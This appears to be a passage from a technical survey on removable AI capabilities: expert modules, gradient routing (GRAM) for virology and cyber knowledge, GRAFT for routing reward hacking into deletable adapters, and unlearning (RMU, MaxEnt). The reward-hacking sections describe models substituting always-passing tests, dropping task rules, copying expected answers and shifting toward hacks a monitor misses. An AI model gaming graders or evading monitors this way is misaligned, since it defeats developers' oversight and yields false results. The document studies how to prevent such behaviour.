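Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, tested whether deleting experts removes a single skill. They used Command A+, a model with 218 billion weights and 128 experts. For each of six kinds of text, they chose the 16 experts most associated with it, and they recorded their predictions before switching anything off. A group counted as a module if switching it off did more damage than switching off 16 random experts, and if the damage to any other kind of text was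 at most a third of the damage to its own. The table gives the increase in loss for five of the groups:

| Experts switched off | Own text | Worst-affected other text | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.43 (English) | 0.24 |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.43 (Arabic) | 0.33 |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.37 (English) | 0.59 |
| Math | 0.37 | 0.08 (general) | 0.22 |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.17 (math) | 0.35 |

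Switching off the sixth group, for general knowledge, did no more damage than switching off random experts. Once Salomone and colleagues took error ranges into account, only the Arabic group passed. Switching off the math group lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on math problems and by 11 on a general reasoning test, so the group is less separate than it looks in the table. These tests were small, with 25 and 80 questions. Arabic may be easier to separate because a router can recognize its script and vocabulary from the tokens alone, whereas math and general reasoning share much of their computation.

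Whole experts may also be too coarse a unit to delete. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) reports that neurons tied to different domains occur in the same experts, although some experts have more than their share of one domain's neurons. Salomone and colleagues cite *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) for the view that experts specialize in fine-grained tasks instead of broad subjects.

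### Clusterability penalties

Training can also encourage a network to split into groups of neurons with few connections between them. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) introduced two methods for doing this, a penalty and a way of setting the starting weights. Simple networks trained with these methods lost little accuracy.

To see why this doesn't separate subjects, take a simple measure of clusterability, the share of the total squared weight that lies inside the groups:

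C = Σ_inside w² / Σ_all w²

If no connection crosses between groups, C is 1. But C doesn't measure what each group has learned. Two unconnected groups whose outputs are added together could each learn half of biology and half of history. C would still be 1, but deleting either group would damage the network's knowledge of both subjects. Roland and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Golechha and colleagues in which a clusterability loss produced smaller circuits but no increase in specialization by task.

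### Grouping experts by document

Document boundaries give a weak but useful hint about the subject. Most documents stay on one subject, so Wang, Bhagia and Min make all the tokens in a document share a pool of experts. During training, the model averages the router's probabilities over the document and keeps the d experts with the highest averages. The router then picks eight experts from this pool for each token. The pool size d varies at random between documents so that the finished model works with groups of experts of any size. The researchers also compute the load-balancing term over many documents at once, which lets different documents use different experts.

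They trained a model of this kind with 14 billion weights, of which about one billion are active for each token, and compared it with a standard mixture-of-experts model. For each subject in a broad knowledge test, they kept only the most relevant experts:

| Experts kept | Points lost, document pools | Points lost, standard model |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | About 1 | About 10 |
| 12.5% | About 3 | About 15 |

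Experts grouped by topics such as health or US politics in the new model, and by word types such as prepositions in the standard model. With all experts switched on, the new model scored slightly lower on four of five sets of tests (for example, 12.0 versus 13.9 on grade-school math) and slightly higher on the fifth.

These results show that a small group of experts is enough to handle a subject. Switching off those experts removes the subject only if the remaining ones can't handle it. Wang, Bhagia and Min suggest that developers could switch off the experts for biomedical knowledge in risky settings, but they did not test this.

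### One expert per label

*DEMix Layers* (Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) replaced the learned router with a label giving each document's source. The training data came from eight sources, including medical papers, court opinions and Reddit. Each source had its own expert in every layer, trained only on documents from that source. The rest of the network, including the attention layers, learned from all the text.

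To test removal, the researchers switched off one expert at a time and let the others process its text. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss, so higher values mean worse prediction. In their smallest model, average perplexity on the affected source rose from 18.2 to 28.5. A model trained without that source had a perplexity of 30.6, so switching off the expert produced about 83% of the increase that came from leaving the source out of training. However, switching off an expert doesn't guarantee removal, because the shared layers also learned from its text.

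Separate experts can't learn from each other's data, and this worsens performance most when sources overlap. In the largest models, average perplexity was 13.8 both with separate experts and with ordinary training. But separate experts improved perplexity on computer science papers, from 13.5 to 12.2, and worsened it on Reddit, from 28.4 to 30.6. Gururangan and colleagues reduced this problem by estimating which sources a text resembled and mixing the corresponding experts. Perplexity on Reddit fell to 28.1, but results on general web text and one of the two news sources remained worse than with ordinary training.

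*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) gives a stronger guarantee. It lets organizations contribute to a model without sharing their data. Each organization freezes a copy of a public model and trains one additional expert next to the public one. The experts then go into a single model with no joint training. An organization's data affect only its own expert's weights, so deleting that expert removes all influence of the data. The combined model did 41% better than the public model on average across 31 tasks. However, the guarantee covers data rather than skills. If the public text also teaches virology, deleting a virology expert leaves that knowledge in place.

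### Gradient-routed auxiliary modules

A separate expert works badly for a subject with little data, because it has to learn ordinary English from that data too. Roland and colleagues avoid this with gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. Each layer has a large core network that runs on all text and a small module for each subject that a developer may want to remove:

h_out = E₁(h_in) + Σ mᵢ Eᵢ(h_in)

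E₁ is the core, and the sum runs over the modules. The switch mᵢ is 1 when module i is on and 0 when it is off. There is no learned router. During training, the label of each batch determines which parts run and which parts change:

- **Core batch** (general text): The core runs and changes. With probability p_cr, one randomly chosen module also runs and changes.
- **Auxiliary batch** (such as virology): The core and the virology module both run. The module always changes, but the core changes only with probability p_as.

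The attention layers and word embeddings follow the same rules as the core. A third setting, p_af, determines how often training draws on each auxiliary subject. After training, the developer leaves on the modules a user is allowed to use and switches off the rest.

The earlier three-weight network shows the effect of p_as. Suppose the removable weight f changes on every biology text, while the kept weight r₂ changes on only half of them. Then f grows twice as fast as r₂, and training ends at f = 2/3 and r₂ = 1/3. Switching off f leaves a third of the skill. A lower p_as would leave less, but the core would also learn less from biology texts that could help with other subjects.

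### The compute ratio

A given difference in loss can mean a small loss of knowledge on one subject and a large one on another. Roland and colleagues therefore convert each loss into an amount of training. They train an ordinary model on all the data, record its loss on each subject over time, and fit the curve

L(s) = A (s + s₀)^(−α)

where s is the number of training steps and A, s₀ and α are fitted constants. Solving for s gives the number of steps that the ordinary model needs to reach a loss ℓ:

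s(ℓ) = (A/ℓ)^(1/α) − s₀

The compute ratio is this number for the tested model's loss, divided by the number for the ordinary model's final loss. Suppose A = 10, α = 0.1 and s₀ = 0, and the ordinary model trains for 10,000 steps. Its final loss is 10 × 10,000^(−0.1), or about 3.98. If a modular model has a loss of 4.2, the ordinary model reached that loss after (10/4.2)^10, or about 5,850 steps. The compute ratio is therefore about 0.59, although the modular model's loss is only 5.5% higher.

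A good modular model has a ratio near 1 on general text and on the subjects it keeps, and a low ratio on the subjects removed from it. For a removed subject, the ratio of a model trained on data that excludes that subject is a better target than zero, because a model that has learned English can predict much of a virology paper without having learned any virology.

In a small test, Roland and colleagues used children's stories on 48 topics and made four topics removable. They compared GRAM with data filtering and with LoRA branches. Data filtering trains a separate model for each set of permitted topics. For the LoRA branches, they trained a model on the core topics, froze it, and trained one adapter for each removable topic.

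| Method | Core topics | Kept topics | Removed topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| LoRA branches | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 |

GRAM nearly matched filtering on all three measures with a single training run. The LoRA branches scored lower on removed topics, but probably partly because the model was weaker overall, since their core score was also lower. DEMix scored low on everything because the experts for rare topics had too little text to learn from.

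Tests on the same stories show how the two probabilities affect the scores. As p_as rose from 0 to 1, the core score increased from 0.90 to 0.97 and the score on kept topics from 0.88 to 1.04, but the score on removed topics also increased, from 0.69 to 0.89. With p_cr at 0, the modules were never trained on core text, and switching one on lowered the core score from 0.98 to 0.87. With p_cr between 0.4 and 0.8, the core score was about 0.93 with or without a module. With p_cr at 1, the core depended on having a module on, and its score without any fell to 0.79. Both settings therefore work best at moderate values.

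The method also worked when the researchers increased the number of removable topics from 4 to 20. Scores for core and kept topics stayed roughly constant, though removal became slightly weaker.

### Four specialist subjects

The main test used models with 800 million weights and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a specialized or private codebase. Each subject had about 40 million tokens, compared with 16 billion tokens of general text. The general text included research papers on other subjects in the same format, so that a high loss on virology papers would reflect missing knowledge of virology rather than unfamiliar formatting.

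GRAM and the LoRA branches gave roughly the same results as filtering, whether on general text, kept subjects or removed subjects. Filtering needed five training runs to produce five versions of the model, one with no specialist subject and four with one subject each. GRAM and the LoRA branches produced all five with the compute of one run. A developer can also run a module at partial strength. As the researchers turned up the virology module from 0 to 1, the model's compute ratio on virology rose steadily to about 0.98, while the ratio on general text hardly changed. The LoRA adapter reached about 0.95 on virology.

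The success of the LoRA branches is not very surprising, because with complete labels the frozen base model never sees the specialist text. Switching off every adapter therefore leaves a model trained on filtered data. Roland and colleagues also swapped the two types of module in models with 100 million weights, using LoRA adapters in GRAM and small feedforward networks in the branches. The results depended on how they trained the modules and hardly at all on the type. The test also favored LoRA because the adapters, which have limited capacity, had to learn from only a small amount of text.

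### Combining modules and coping with missing labels

GRAM did better than LoRA when several modules were on at once. Its virology score stayed high when the other three modules were also on, whereas the LoRA model got worse on every subject when all four adapters were on. This matters because a company might want to give a hospital both virology and cybersecurity, which is one of the 2⁴ = 16 combinations that four modules allow.

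Roland and colleagues don't know why GRAM's modules combine better than the LoRA adapters, even though no labeled batch runs all the modules together. One possible reason is that GRAM's modules sometimes run on general text during training, so they learn not to interfere with how the model processes it. That can't be the whole explanation, since the LoRA adapters also trained on a mixture of general and specialist text.

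GRAM's advantage over filtering when half of the labels are missing, mentioned earlier, also holds against the LoRA branches. The models in this test had 400 million weights. For unlabeled text, GRAM ran and updated the core and every module. Filtering and the LoRA branches treated this text as general, so their core models learned the specialist subjects from it. With all modules or adapters off, the scores were:

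| Method | General text | Removed subjects |
|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| LoRA branches | Not stated | 0.85 |

Absorption probably explains this result, but getting it also required changing GRAM's design. Each module shrank from about 10% of the ordinary feedforward network's size to 1.25%, and the core shrank to 95%. The researchers also hid labels across the whole dataset, whereas a real classifier might consistently miss one kind of text, such as virology written for a general audience. The modules might then have no labeled examples close enough to that text to absorb it.

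### From 50 million to 5 billion weights

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven model sizes, using more training data for larger models. They tested the version that keeps virology and removes the other three subjects. With all three methods, scores on the removed subjects fell as the models grew, while scores on general text stayed close to the ordinary model's. GRAM and the LoRA branches scored close to filtering at every size.

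The researchers suggest that small models improve on specialist text mostly by learning general English, which a filtered model learns too. Larger models gain more from the specialist facts themselves, so without those facts they miss a larger share of the ordinary model's progress.

The one anomaly is that GRAM's score on virology, the subject it was meant to keep, jumped above the trend at 5 billion weights, probably because of a change in the training procedure. Large training runs add up the gradients from several small batches before each update. In the smaller GRAM models, all the small batches in an update had the same routing, which weakened learning in the modules. The researchers had compensated by drawing on specialist text three or four times as often. At 5 billion weights, they began mixing batches with different routing within each update but kept the extra specialist text.

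A check at 200 million weights supports this explanation. Without the extra text, mixing the batches raised GRAM's score on the kept subject from 0.75 to 1.11 and left its score on removed subjects almost unchanged (0.70 and 0.69). This check and the tests at 2 and 5 billion weights each used a single run. The jump is therefore not evidence that GRAM gets better at keeping skills as models grow. The evidence on removal is stronger, because the trend is the same at all seven sizes and with all three methods.

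### Removing a single article

GRAM needs one module per subject, which would be impractical for millions of documents. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) made each of about six million Wikipedia articles removable from a model with one billion weights. Every layer has 500 shared neurons that are always on and a pool of 8,000 others. Each article's title determines a random set of 100 neurons from the pool, and the rest of the pool is off when the model trains on that article. Two articles share 100 × 100/8,000, or 1.25, of these neurons on average, so each article has a nearly separate set without needing neurons of its own.

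Facts unique to one article are not labeled as such. Both the shared neurons and the article's own set can learn such a fact, but training on every other article also changes the shared neurons and tends to overwrite the fact there. The article's own set is subject to far less interference, so it learns the fact first. As in absorption, training then puts little pressure on the shared neurons to learn it, so they mainly retain what many articles repeat.

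Ghosal and colleagues removed an article by running the model with the neurons of the most similar other article instead. The model lost the facts found only in the removed article but kept those shared with other articles, much like a model retrained without the removed article. The design did not measurably reduce accuracy on four standard tests, averaging 0.560 compared with 0.555 for an ordinary model of the same size.

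The same mechanism makes this design a poor fit for many safety problems. A tendency such as flattery appears in very many documents, so it should end up in the shared neurons, and removing any one source's neurons would leave it almost intact. The developer must also define the sources before training. If someone later wants to remove a subject that spans several sources, no set of neurons will correspond to it.

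### Limits of separate modules

Roland and colleagues warn that some skills may overlap too heavily for any architecture to separate. Knowledge of how to make vaccines, for example, overlaps with knowledge of how to make biological weapons. A virology module would contain both, so switching it off would remove both.

They also measured only how well the models predict text. Prediction loss usually tracks performance on practical tasks, but a model could predict virology papers poorly and still answer some dangerous questions. They did not test whether further training the model as an assistant would strengthen the separation or move knowledge from the modules into the core.

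A developer can keep the later training in a separate module too. In *Growing and Transferring Pathways for LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Tian, Li and Wang (2026) froze several pretrained models and added a small attention branch and a small feedforward branch to every layer. Reinforcement learning on math changed only these branches. A Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights then solved 73.0% of problems on a standard math test, compared with 75.0% when training changed all the weights and 65.7% with LoRA. Removing the branches would restore the original model exactly, but it would also remove everything the model learned from reinforcement learning. If the model had learned to exploit its grader as well as to solve math problems, both skills would be in the same branches.

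## Routing reward hacking into removable weights

Gradient routing could also separate reward hacking (exploiting a grader's errors) from the skills a model learns in the same training run. This requires the developer to identify some exploits as they occur. In October 2026, Ward and colleagues tested this use of gradient routing with a method called GRAFT (gradient routing adapter fine tuning).

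### Why a penalty may not be enough

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) lists cases of reward hacking in leading companies' models, including flattering users, cheating on machine-learning tasks by using the test data, and overriding the programs that check code.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They distinguish the true reward, which measures what the developer wants, from the proxy reward that training uses. Let J(π) be the average reward of a policy π, meaning a way of choosing actions. The proxy is unhackable if, for every pair of policies,

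J_proxy(π₂) > J_proxy(π₁) implies J_true(π₂) ≥ J_true(π₁)

Suppose an honest solution earns 1 on both the proxy and the true reward, a failure earns 0 on both, and a faked solution earns 1 on the proxy but 0 on the true reward. A model that honestly solves half its tasks and fails the rest averages 0.5 on both. If it instead fakes every solution, its proxy reward rises to 1 and its true reward falls to 0, so the proxy is hackable. Skalse and colleagues proved that almost every imperfect proxy is hackable. If all policies are possible, a proxy that ranks them differently from the true reward can be unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant.

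One remedy is to add a monitor, a program or second model that flags suspicious attempts, and to subtract a penalty from their scores. This can work even if the monitor makes mistakes. In one of Wong and colleagues' experiments, code earned 0.5 for compiling and 3 for passing the tests, and a flagged attempt lost 3. The model, Qwen3-4B, solved about 35% of the problems honestly at the point when hacking usually took off. With a monitor that is right 90% of the time and makes its errors at random, the average rewards are

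hacking: 0.5 + 3 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

honest attempts: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

Honest attempts earn more, so training favors them. But real monitors make systematic errors. If a monitor always misses one form of hacking, that form earns the full 3.5, however accurate the monitor is overall. A penalty then removes the forms the monitor catches and can push the model toward the forms it misses.

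Wong and colleagues trained the model ten times per condition. Most runs still ended in reward hacking when the penalties came from a language model judge or from a classifier on the trained model's activations. Simulated monitors with random errors did at least as well, even when they were less accurate.

Better-designed monitoring helped in some settings. Using easier problems reduced the share of unmonitored runs that ended in hacking from 100% to 60%. In two other tasks, combining easier problems with a stronger judge that flagged more attempts reduced flattery in medical chats to the level of a model trained without the loophole and fully suppressed invented facts in biographies. Still, Wong and colleagues conclude that no intervention fully removed reward hacking without reducing performance somewhat. A monitor's accuracy before training also doesn't reliably predict how well its penalties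 will work.

### How GRAFT works

GRAFT uses the monitor's flags to decide which weights an attempt may change, and leaves the scores alone:

1. **Add two adapters.** The developer freezes a pretrained model and adds two adapters of equal size to the feedforward network in every layer. The retain adapter will stay in the finished model, and the forget adapter will not.
2. **Attempt the tasks.** With both adapters on, the model makes several attempts at each task. The grader scores them and the monitor flags some of them.
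3. **Route the updates.** An unflagged attempt changes both adapters. A flagged attempt changes only the forget adapter, and its update counts double.
4. **Train on an anchor.** The developer switches the forget adapter off and trains the retain adapter in an anchor environment, a set of similar tasks without the loophole.
5. **Ablate.** After many rounds of steps 2 to 4, the developer deletes the forget adapter.

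The monitor never lowers a score, so an undetected hack scores no higher than a detected one, and the model gains nothing by switching to undetected hacks. Doubling the update for flagged attempts serves the same purpose. An unflagged attempt updates two adapters and a flagged one updates only one, so without the doubling the model would learn flagged behavior more slowly, and the flags would act as a mild penalty.

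The anchor tasks prepare the retain adapter to work without the forget adapter. The forget adapter is always on during the main tasks, so those tasks never train the version of the model that users will receive.

Ward and colleagues also changed how the algorithm compares attempts. Ordinarily it subtracts the average score of all attempts at the same task from each attempt's score, then divides by the spread of those scores. Suppose that two flagged hacks score 1 each, an honest success scores 1 and an honest failure scores 0. The average is 0.75, so before the division the success gets +0.25 and the failure −0.75. Only these two attempts change the retain adapter, and together they push it away from honest attempts. GRAFT leaves flagged attempts out of the average, which lowers it to 0.5. The success then gets +0.5 and the failure −0.5, which sum to zero.

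### Why the optimizer has to change

A small calculation shows how the Adam optimizer's scaling would undo part of the routing:

step ∝ m / √v

Here m is a running average of the gradient and v is a running average of its square. Suppose a weight in the forget adapter would have a steady gradient of 1 without routing, and routing doubles it to 2. Then m and √v both become 2, and the step is still 1. Likewise, if masking halves the gradient of a weight in the retain adapter, m and √v both fall to 0.5, and the step is still 1. The mask still keeps flagged attempts out of the retain adapter, but the intended balance between the adapters disappears.

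Because GRAFT computes v from the unmasked gradients, √v stays at 1 for both weights, and their steps become 2 and 0.5, as intended.

The type of adapter also made a difference. Ward and colleagues found that LoRA separated the two behaviors less well than small feedforward networks did. Two LoRA adapters on the same matrix add their changes together:

W + Δ₁ + Δ₂

If Δ₁ and Δ₂ could each be any matrix, the loss would have the same gradient with respect to both, so every unflagged attempt would update both adapters in the same way. Low-rank adapters probably have a weaker form of this problem. Separate feedforward networks have their own hidden units, so they can learn different things from the same attempt. The type of module had made little difference when removing subjects such as virology, perhaps because the modules were separated mostly by labeled text.

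### An arithmetic task with an editable test

The main experiment used Qwen3-8B and a number game. The model receives a few numbers, such as 44, 19 and 35, and must combine them to reach a target, such as 98, using each number once. It returns a solution and a test to check it, and earns full reward if the solution passes that test. It can therefore cheat by substituting a test that always passes, removing the rule that it must use each number once, or swapping in an easier problem. The monitor caught every case where the model substituted a test that always passes, but no cases of the other two cheats.

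The starting model had already seen some cheating in supervised finetuning, which made it explore hacks more consistently. For the anchor, the researchers used ordinary programming problems. They ran GRAFT eight times and each of the alternatives in the first two rows below three times:

| Training | Answers with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Penalty for flagged attempts | About 26% |
| Two adapters, no routing | About 22% |
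| GRAFT | 1.6% |
| Starting model | 4.7% |

The penalty eliminated the first kind of cheating, but the model learned to remove the rule about using each number once instead. Larger and smaller penalties gave similar results. A developer relying on this monitor would have seen no hacking. When Ward and colleagues chose among the alternatives to GRAFT using only the proxy reward and the monitor's flags, they picked a penalty-trained model that hacked on 28% of attempts.

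Before ablation, the GRAFT model substituted the test on up to 38% of attempts. Deleting the forget adapter removed nearly all of these substitutions, and the undetected kinds of cheating never rose above their starting rates. On a version of the game with no way to cheat, the finished model solved roughly 16 percentage points more problems than the starting model, though an appendix to the paper gives the rates as 79.2% for the finished model and 60.2% for the starting model, a gap of 19 points. Training on the anchor problems alone improved the solve rate only slightly, so most of the gain must have come from training on the game.

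The two adapters without routing reached a similar solve rate, so routing accounts for the drop in hacking but not for the better arithmetic. Inoculation prompting and preventative steering reduced hacking less than GRAFT did and left the model worse at the game.

This advantage depended on the task. When the researchers made cheating possible on only half of the prompts, all the methods reached about the same solve rate, and inoculation prompting reduced hacking as much as GRAFT did. In that setting, a developer could get the same result without building a monitor into the training run.

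The forget adapter also learned more than a single hack. On programming problems with editable tests, the model with both adapters hacked on 39.6% of attempts, versus 11.5% for the starting model. It mostly copied the visible tests' expected answers into its code, which had not been possible in the number game. Deleting the forget adapter lowered the rate to 9.9%. But in four of five versions with less familiar prompts, hacking stayed within about two percentage points of the starting model's rate even before deletion.

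### Six toy environments

To vary the conditions, Ward and colleagues also trained a model with 135 million weights in six toy environments. In one, the model answers simple questions and earns 1 for a correct answer. On questions about color, it earns another 0.1 for each of the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite". The monitor flags all of these except "indeed":

| Answer about a banana | Reward | Flagged |
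|---|---|---|
| "A banana is yellow." | 1.0 | No |
| "A banana is actually yellow." | 1.1 | Yes |
| "A banana is indeed yellow." | 1.1 | No |

Penalizing flagged attempts taught the model to say "indeed" every time. Under GRAFT, the model used both flagged and unflagged words during training, and deleting the forget adapter suppressed both. Across the six environments, GRAFT reduced hacking more than any other method tested and still improved on the starting model's performance. Filtering out flagged attempts failed in the same way as penalizing them.

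GRAFT used some penalties here. Suitable anchor tasks were hard to design for such a small model, so the researchers used the same environments as anchors and penalized flagged anchor attempts. Anchor attempts made up a fifth of the total, so the retain adapter had some exposure to the monitor's verdicts.

A monitor that catches only a few hacks can still be useful. The researchers lowered the share of detectable hacks that the monitor flagged from 100% to 50%, 25% and 10%. At every level, GRAFT led to less hacking than the penalty, although it often did worse on the intended task. The kind of hacks the monitor catches can matter more than the number. When the researchers swapped the detectable and undetectable forms in an addition task, the GRAFT model hacked about 60% of the time. The same swap did little harm in two other environments, where the monitor still caught a substantial share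 of the hacks.

Ward and colleagues chose tasks and monitors for which a penalty leads the model to hack undetected, which favored GRAFT over penalties. They didn't measure how often this happens in practice. Wong and colleagues' results suggest that it is common with simple monitors but that developers can sometimes avoid it by using better ones. Neither team compared GRAFT with penalties that use better monitors.

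### Supervised training with few labels

In the largest test, Ward and colleagues used supervised finetuning to train Qwen3-32B on records of other AI models doing multi-step programming tasks. Half of the records contained reward hacking, and the researchers labeled a random fifth of these, or 10% of all the data. Training on the labeled records changed only the forget adapter. Training on the rest, about 44% of which still contained hacking, changed both adapters. A random 1% of the unlabeled records served as the anchor.

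The models then attempted 99 new tasks with exploitable graders. In one version, the prompt included an instruction to look for shortcuts. With this instruction, the GRAFT model never hacked, while the untrained model and a model trained only on honest records each hacked on roughly 30% of tasks. The GRAFT model also solved about as many tasks honestly as the model trained on honest records. A model with two adapters but no routing hacked on about 80% of tasks.

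Without the instruction, the advantage was much less clear. With nearly all the methods, the model hacked on fewer than about 5% of tasks, and two adapters without routing produced more honest solutions than GRAFT. Ward and colleagues also caution that ignoring an explicit request to hack is not necessarily desirable, since a developer testing a grader may want the model to comply.

Each method had only one training run. Zero hacks in 99 tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3% for that one model, and doesn't show how much another run would differ. Reinforcement learning runs can differ widely. *Steering RL Training*, an earlier comparison of penalties, filters and inoculation prompts on Qwen3-4B, found that most runs either suppressed hacking completely or ended with 40–60% hacking, and that a single run would often have led to the wrong conclusion. The labels in the supervised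 test were also a random sample of all the hacks, whereas a real monitor would probably miss some kinds consistently.

### Three possible explanations

Undetected hacks, unlike flagged attempts, can change the retain adapter. Ward and colleagues suggest three reasons why it might still learn little from them.

The forget adapter may remove the model's incentive to explore other hacks. Once the model gets full scores with a detected trick, an undetected trick can't raise its score, so training does little to reinforce it. This explanation fits the number game, where the undetected kinds of cheating never became common. It can't explain the supervised test, where the records were fixed in advance, or the toy environments in which the model kept producing undetected hacks throughout training.

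The second possibility is inoculation, in which the forget adapter already makes all forms of hacking likely, so an undetected hack leaves little for the retain adapter to learn. In the supervised test, the researchers compared GRAFT with an inoculation adapter that they trained on the labeled hacks and then froze. GRAFT did better, so inoculation by a fixed adapter is probably not the whole explanation. But the comparison used only one run of each method, and it doesn't rule out inoculation by an adapter that keeps learning.

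Absorption would happen because updates from undetected hacks mainly strengthen features that the forget adapter already has. The direct evidence for this is weak. Shilov and colleagues found that Spanish text mainly changed the weights reserved for Spanish, but Ward and colleagues saw no similarly strong separation of gradients in exploratory tests on their toy environments.

This uncertainty matters to developers because each explanation predicts a different weakness. For example, if GRAFT works mainly by making exploration unnecessary, it should fail when an undetected hack gets much more reward than the detected ones.

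### When the method fails

The effect that discourages new hacks can also discourage honest work. In a harder version of a toy sorting task, the model could earn reward by copying the list it received instead of sorting it. It learned to copy on every prompt, even where copying earned nothing extra. The retain adapter couldn't learn to sort because there were no honest attempts to reinforce. A penalty did slightly better here because it lowered the reward for copying, which made the model try something else.

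GRAFT can also remove useful skills, because honest attempts update both adapters and part of what the model learns from them may go into the forget adapter. Anchor training should limit this loss. Without it, performance on the intended task fell to nearly zero in two toy environments and below the starting model's level in a third. In the number game, leaving out the anchor made no significant difference, with 77.8% of problems solved and 0.4% hacking. But anchor training uses tasks known to be free of loopholes, and a developer with an imperfect grader may not have any.

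The opposite failure occurs when the forget adapter learns a form of hacking too specific to cover the undetected hacks, so the retain adapter learns those in the ordinary way. This may have happened after the swap in the addition task.

Developers can combine the two approaches by penalizing forms of hacking that a monitor catches reliably, especially those that would crowd out honest attempts, and using routing where a monitor catches some hacks but misses others. Ward and colleagues used simple rule-based monitors in their reinforcement learning experiments, so they didn't test GRAFT with the language-model judges that companies would probably use. The experiments also involved single answers, whereas much of today's reinforcement learning trains agents that work through many steps.

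### The original gridworld test

One of the first uses of gradient routing, in 2024, was in reinforcement learning. An agent moved around a simulated five-by-five grid that contained a diamond and a ghost. It was supposed to reach the diamond, but the grader could tell the two apart in only some episodes, and the agent could observe which ones. In the other episodes, reaching either object earned a reward. With ordinary training, the agent learned to avoid the ghost when the grader could identify it and to head for whichever object was closer in the other episodes.

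The researchers gave the network one module for each destination. Labeled episodes updated only the matching module, while unlabeled episodes updated both. After training, they ran the diamond module alone. With 5% of episodes labeled, it did about as well as the other methods did with six times as many labeled episodes.

Critics later repeated the experiment and found that early stopping, a much simpler method, roughly matched routing, although it did slightly worse when only 1% of episodes had labels. Ordinary training performed well at first and got worse only as the agent learned to exploit the unlabeled episodes. The critics therefore set aside some labeled episodes, checked the agent on them during training and kept the version that scored best. They also argued that the test gave the developer an unusual advantage, since the few labels were completely reliable.

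Early stopping worked because the labeled episodes were representative of the rest. In the number game, the monitor never flagged two of the three kinds of cheating, so the labeled episodes wouldn't be representative, and a developer couldn't use the flags to tell when those two kinds began. But Ward and colleagues didn't compare their method with early stopping, so it might also have reduced hacking in some of their tasks.

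### Routing without labels

A 2026 experiment tried to avoid using a monitor. It used Qwen3-4B and the programming task from *Steering RL Training*, in which the model can replace the function that tests its code. The researcher wrote pairs of honest and cheating solutions and, as in preventative steering, averaged the differences between the model's activations on them. The resulting vector was meant to identify cheating attempts during training.

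At first this seemed to work, and hacking in the finished model fell to zero. But a vector built from the difference between vampires and werewolves worked equally well. To save time, the researcher had inserted cheating solutions from another source into the training data, so almost any meaningful vector could separate these solutions from the model's own writing. Once the model produced all the attempts itself, none of the vectors made without labels was accurate enough for routing.

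The researcher then dropped the routing and used the pairs only to set the starting weights of two LoRA adapters, one pointing toward cheating and the other away from it. Every attempt updated both. After training, the model hacked on 52.9% of attempts with both adapters and on 19.5% without the cheating one, a reduction of

1 − 0.195/0.529 ≈ 63%

It isn't clear how much of this came from the contrast between honest and cheating solutions. In a control run with the directions reversed, the finished model still hacked on only about 22% of attempts. It solved about 15% of problems, compared with 17.2% in the main run. Both runs lasted 30 steps, and the evaluation used only 32 problems, too few to distinguish such similar results.

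## Unlearning after training, and testing whether a removal holds

Gradient routing and separate modules have to be in place before a model learns the unwanted skill. Most existing models were trained without either, so a developer who finds too much virology knowledge in a finished model needs another method. Unlearning removes a specific skill or piece of knowledge from a trained model. It takes far less compute than retraining, and an unlearned model can score close to chance on questions about the removed subject. But a short round of finetuning usually restores most of the knowledge.

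### Two unlearning methods

Unlearning methods usually finetune the model on two losses at once. A forget loss lowers the model's performance on the forget set, and a retain loss preserves its performance on the retain set.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) does this through the activations at one chosen layer. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes the current form. The developer picks a random direction u and trains the model so that its activations on forget text move to the point c·u, whatever the text is about. On retain text, the activations should stay where they were:

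L = ‖h(forget) − c·u‖² + α ‖h(retain) − h₀(retain)‖²

Here h and h₀ are the activations of the current and original models, c sets how far away the target is, and α weights the retain loss, a feature-distance penalty like those described earlier. After training, the later layers receive roughly the same meaningless signal for every biology text.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced the approach along with a test of 4,157 four-choice questions on knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. An early version, CUT, moved the activations along the difference between those for "You are a novice at bioterrorism" and those for the same sentence with "an expert", rather than in a random direction. This lowered the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, an open model, from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions, where guessing gives 25%. On a broad knowledge test, accuracy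 fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. But the model also lost knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which the researchers had hoped to keep.

Entropy maximization (MaxEnt) works on the model's output instead. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, train the model to spread its probability evenly over the whole vocabulary at every token of the forget text. If Pₜ is the model's prediction for token t and U gives each of the K possible tokens a probability of 1/K, the forget loss is

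L_forget = (1/T) Σ D_KL(Pₜ‖U), where D_KL(Pₜ‖U) = log K − H(Pₜ)

Minimizing this loss therefore maximizes the entropy H. With four possible tokens, a model that assigns 97% probability to one token and 1% to each of the others has a loss of 1.22, and a model that assigns 25% to each has a loss of zero. Yuan and colleagues chose this target because a network with random starting weights contains no information about the forget set, so its predictions are only guesses. The retain loss is the ordinary prediction loss on the retain set.

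It also matters that the forget loss cannot go below zero. Gradient ascent, an older method, pushes the prediction loss on forget text upward with no stopping point, so it can ruin the whole model. When Yuan and colleagues removed knowledge of 20 real people from Llama 3 8B, the average score on five general tests fell from 0.57 to 0.53 with MaxEnt and to 0.37 or lower with gradient ascent.

### Hidden knowledge and removed knowledge

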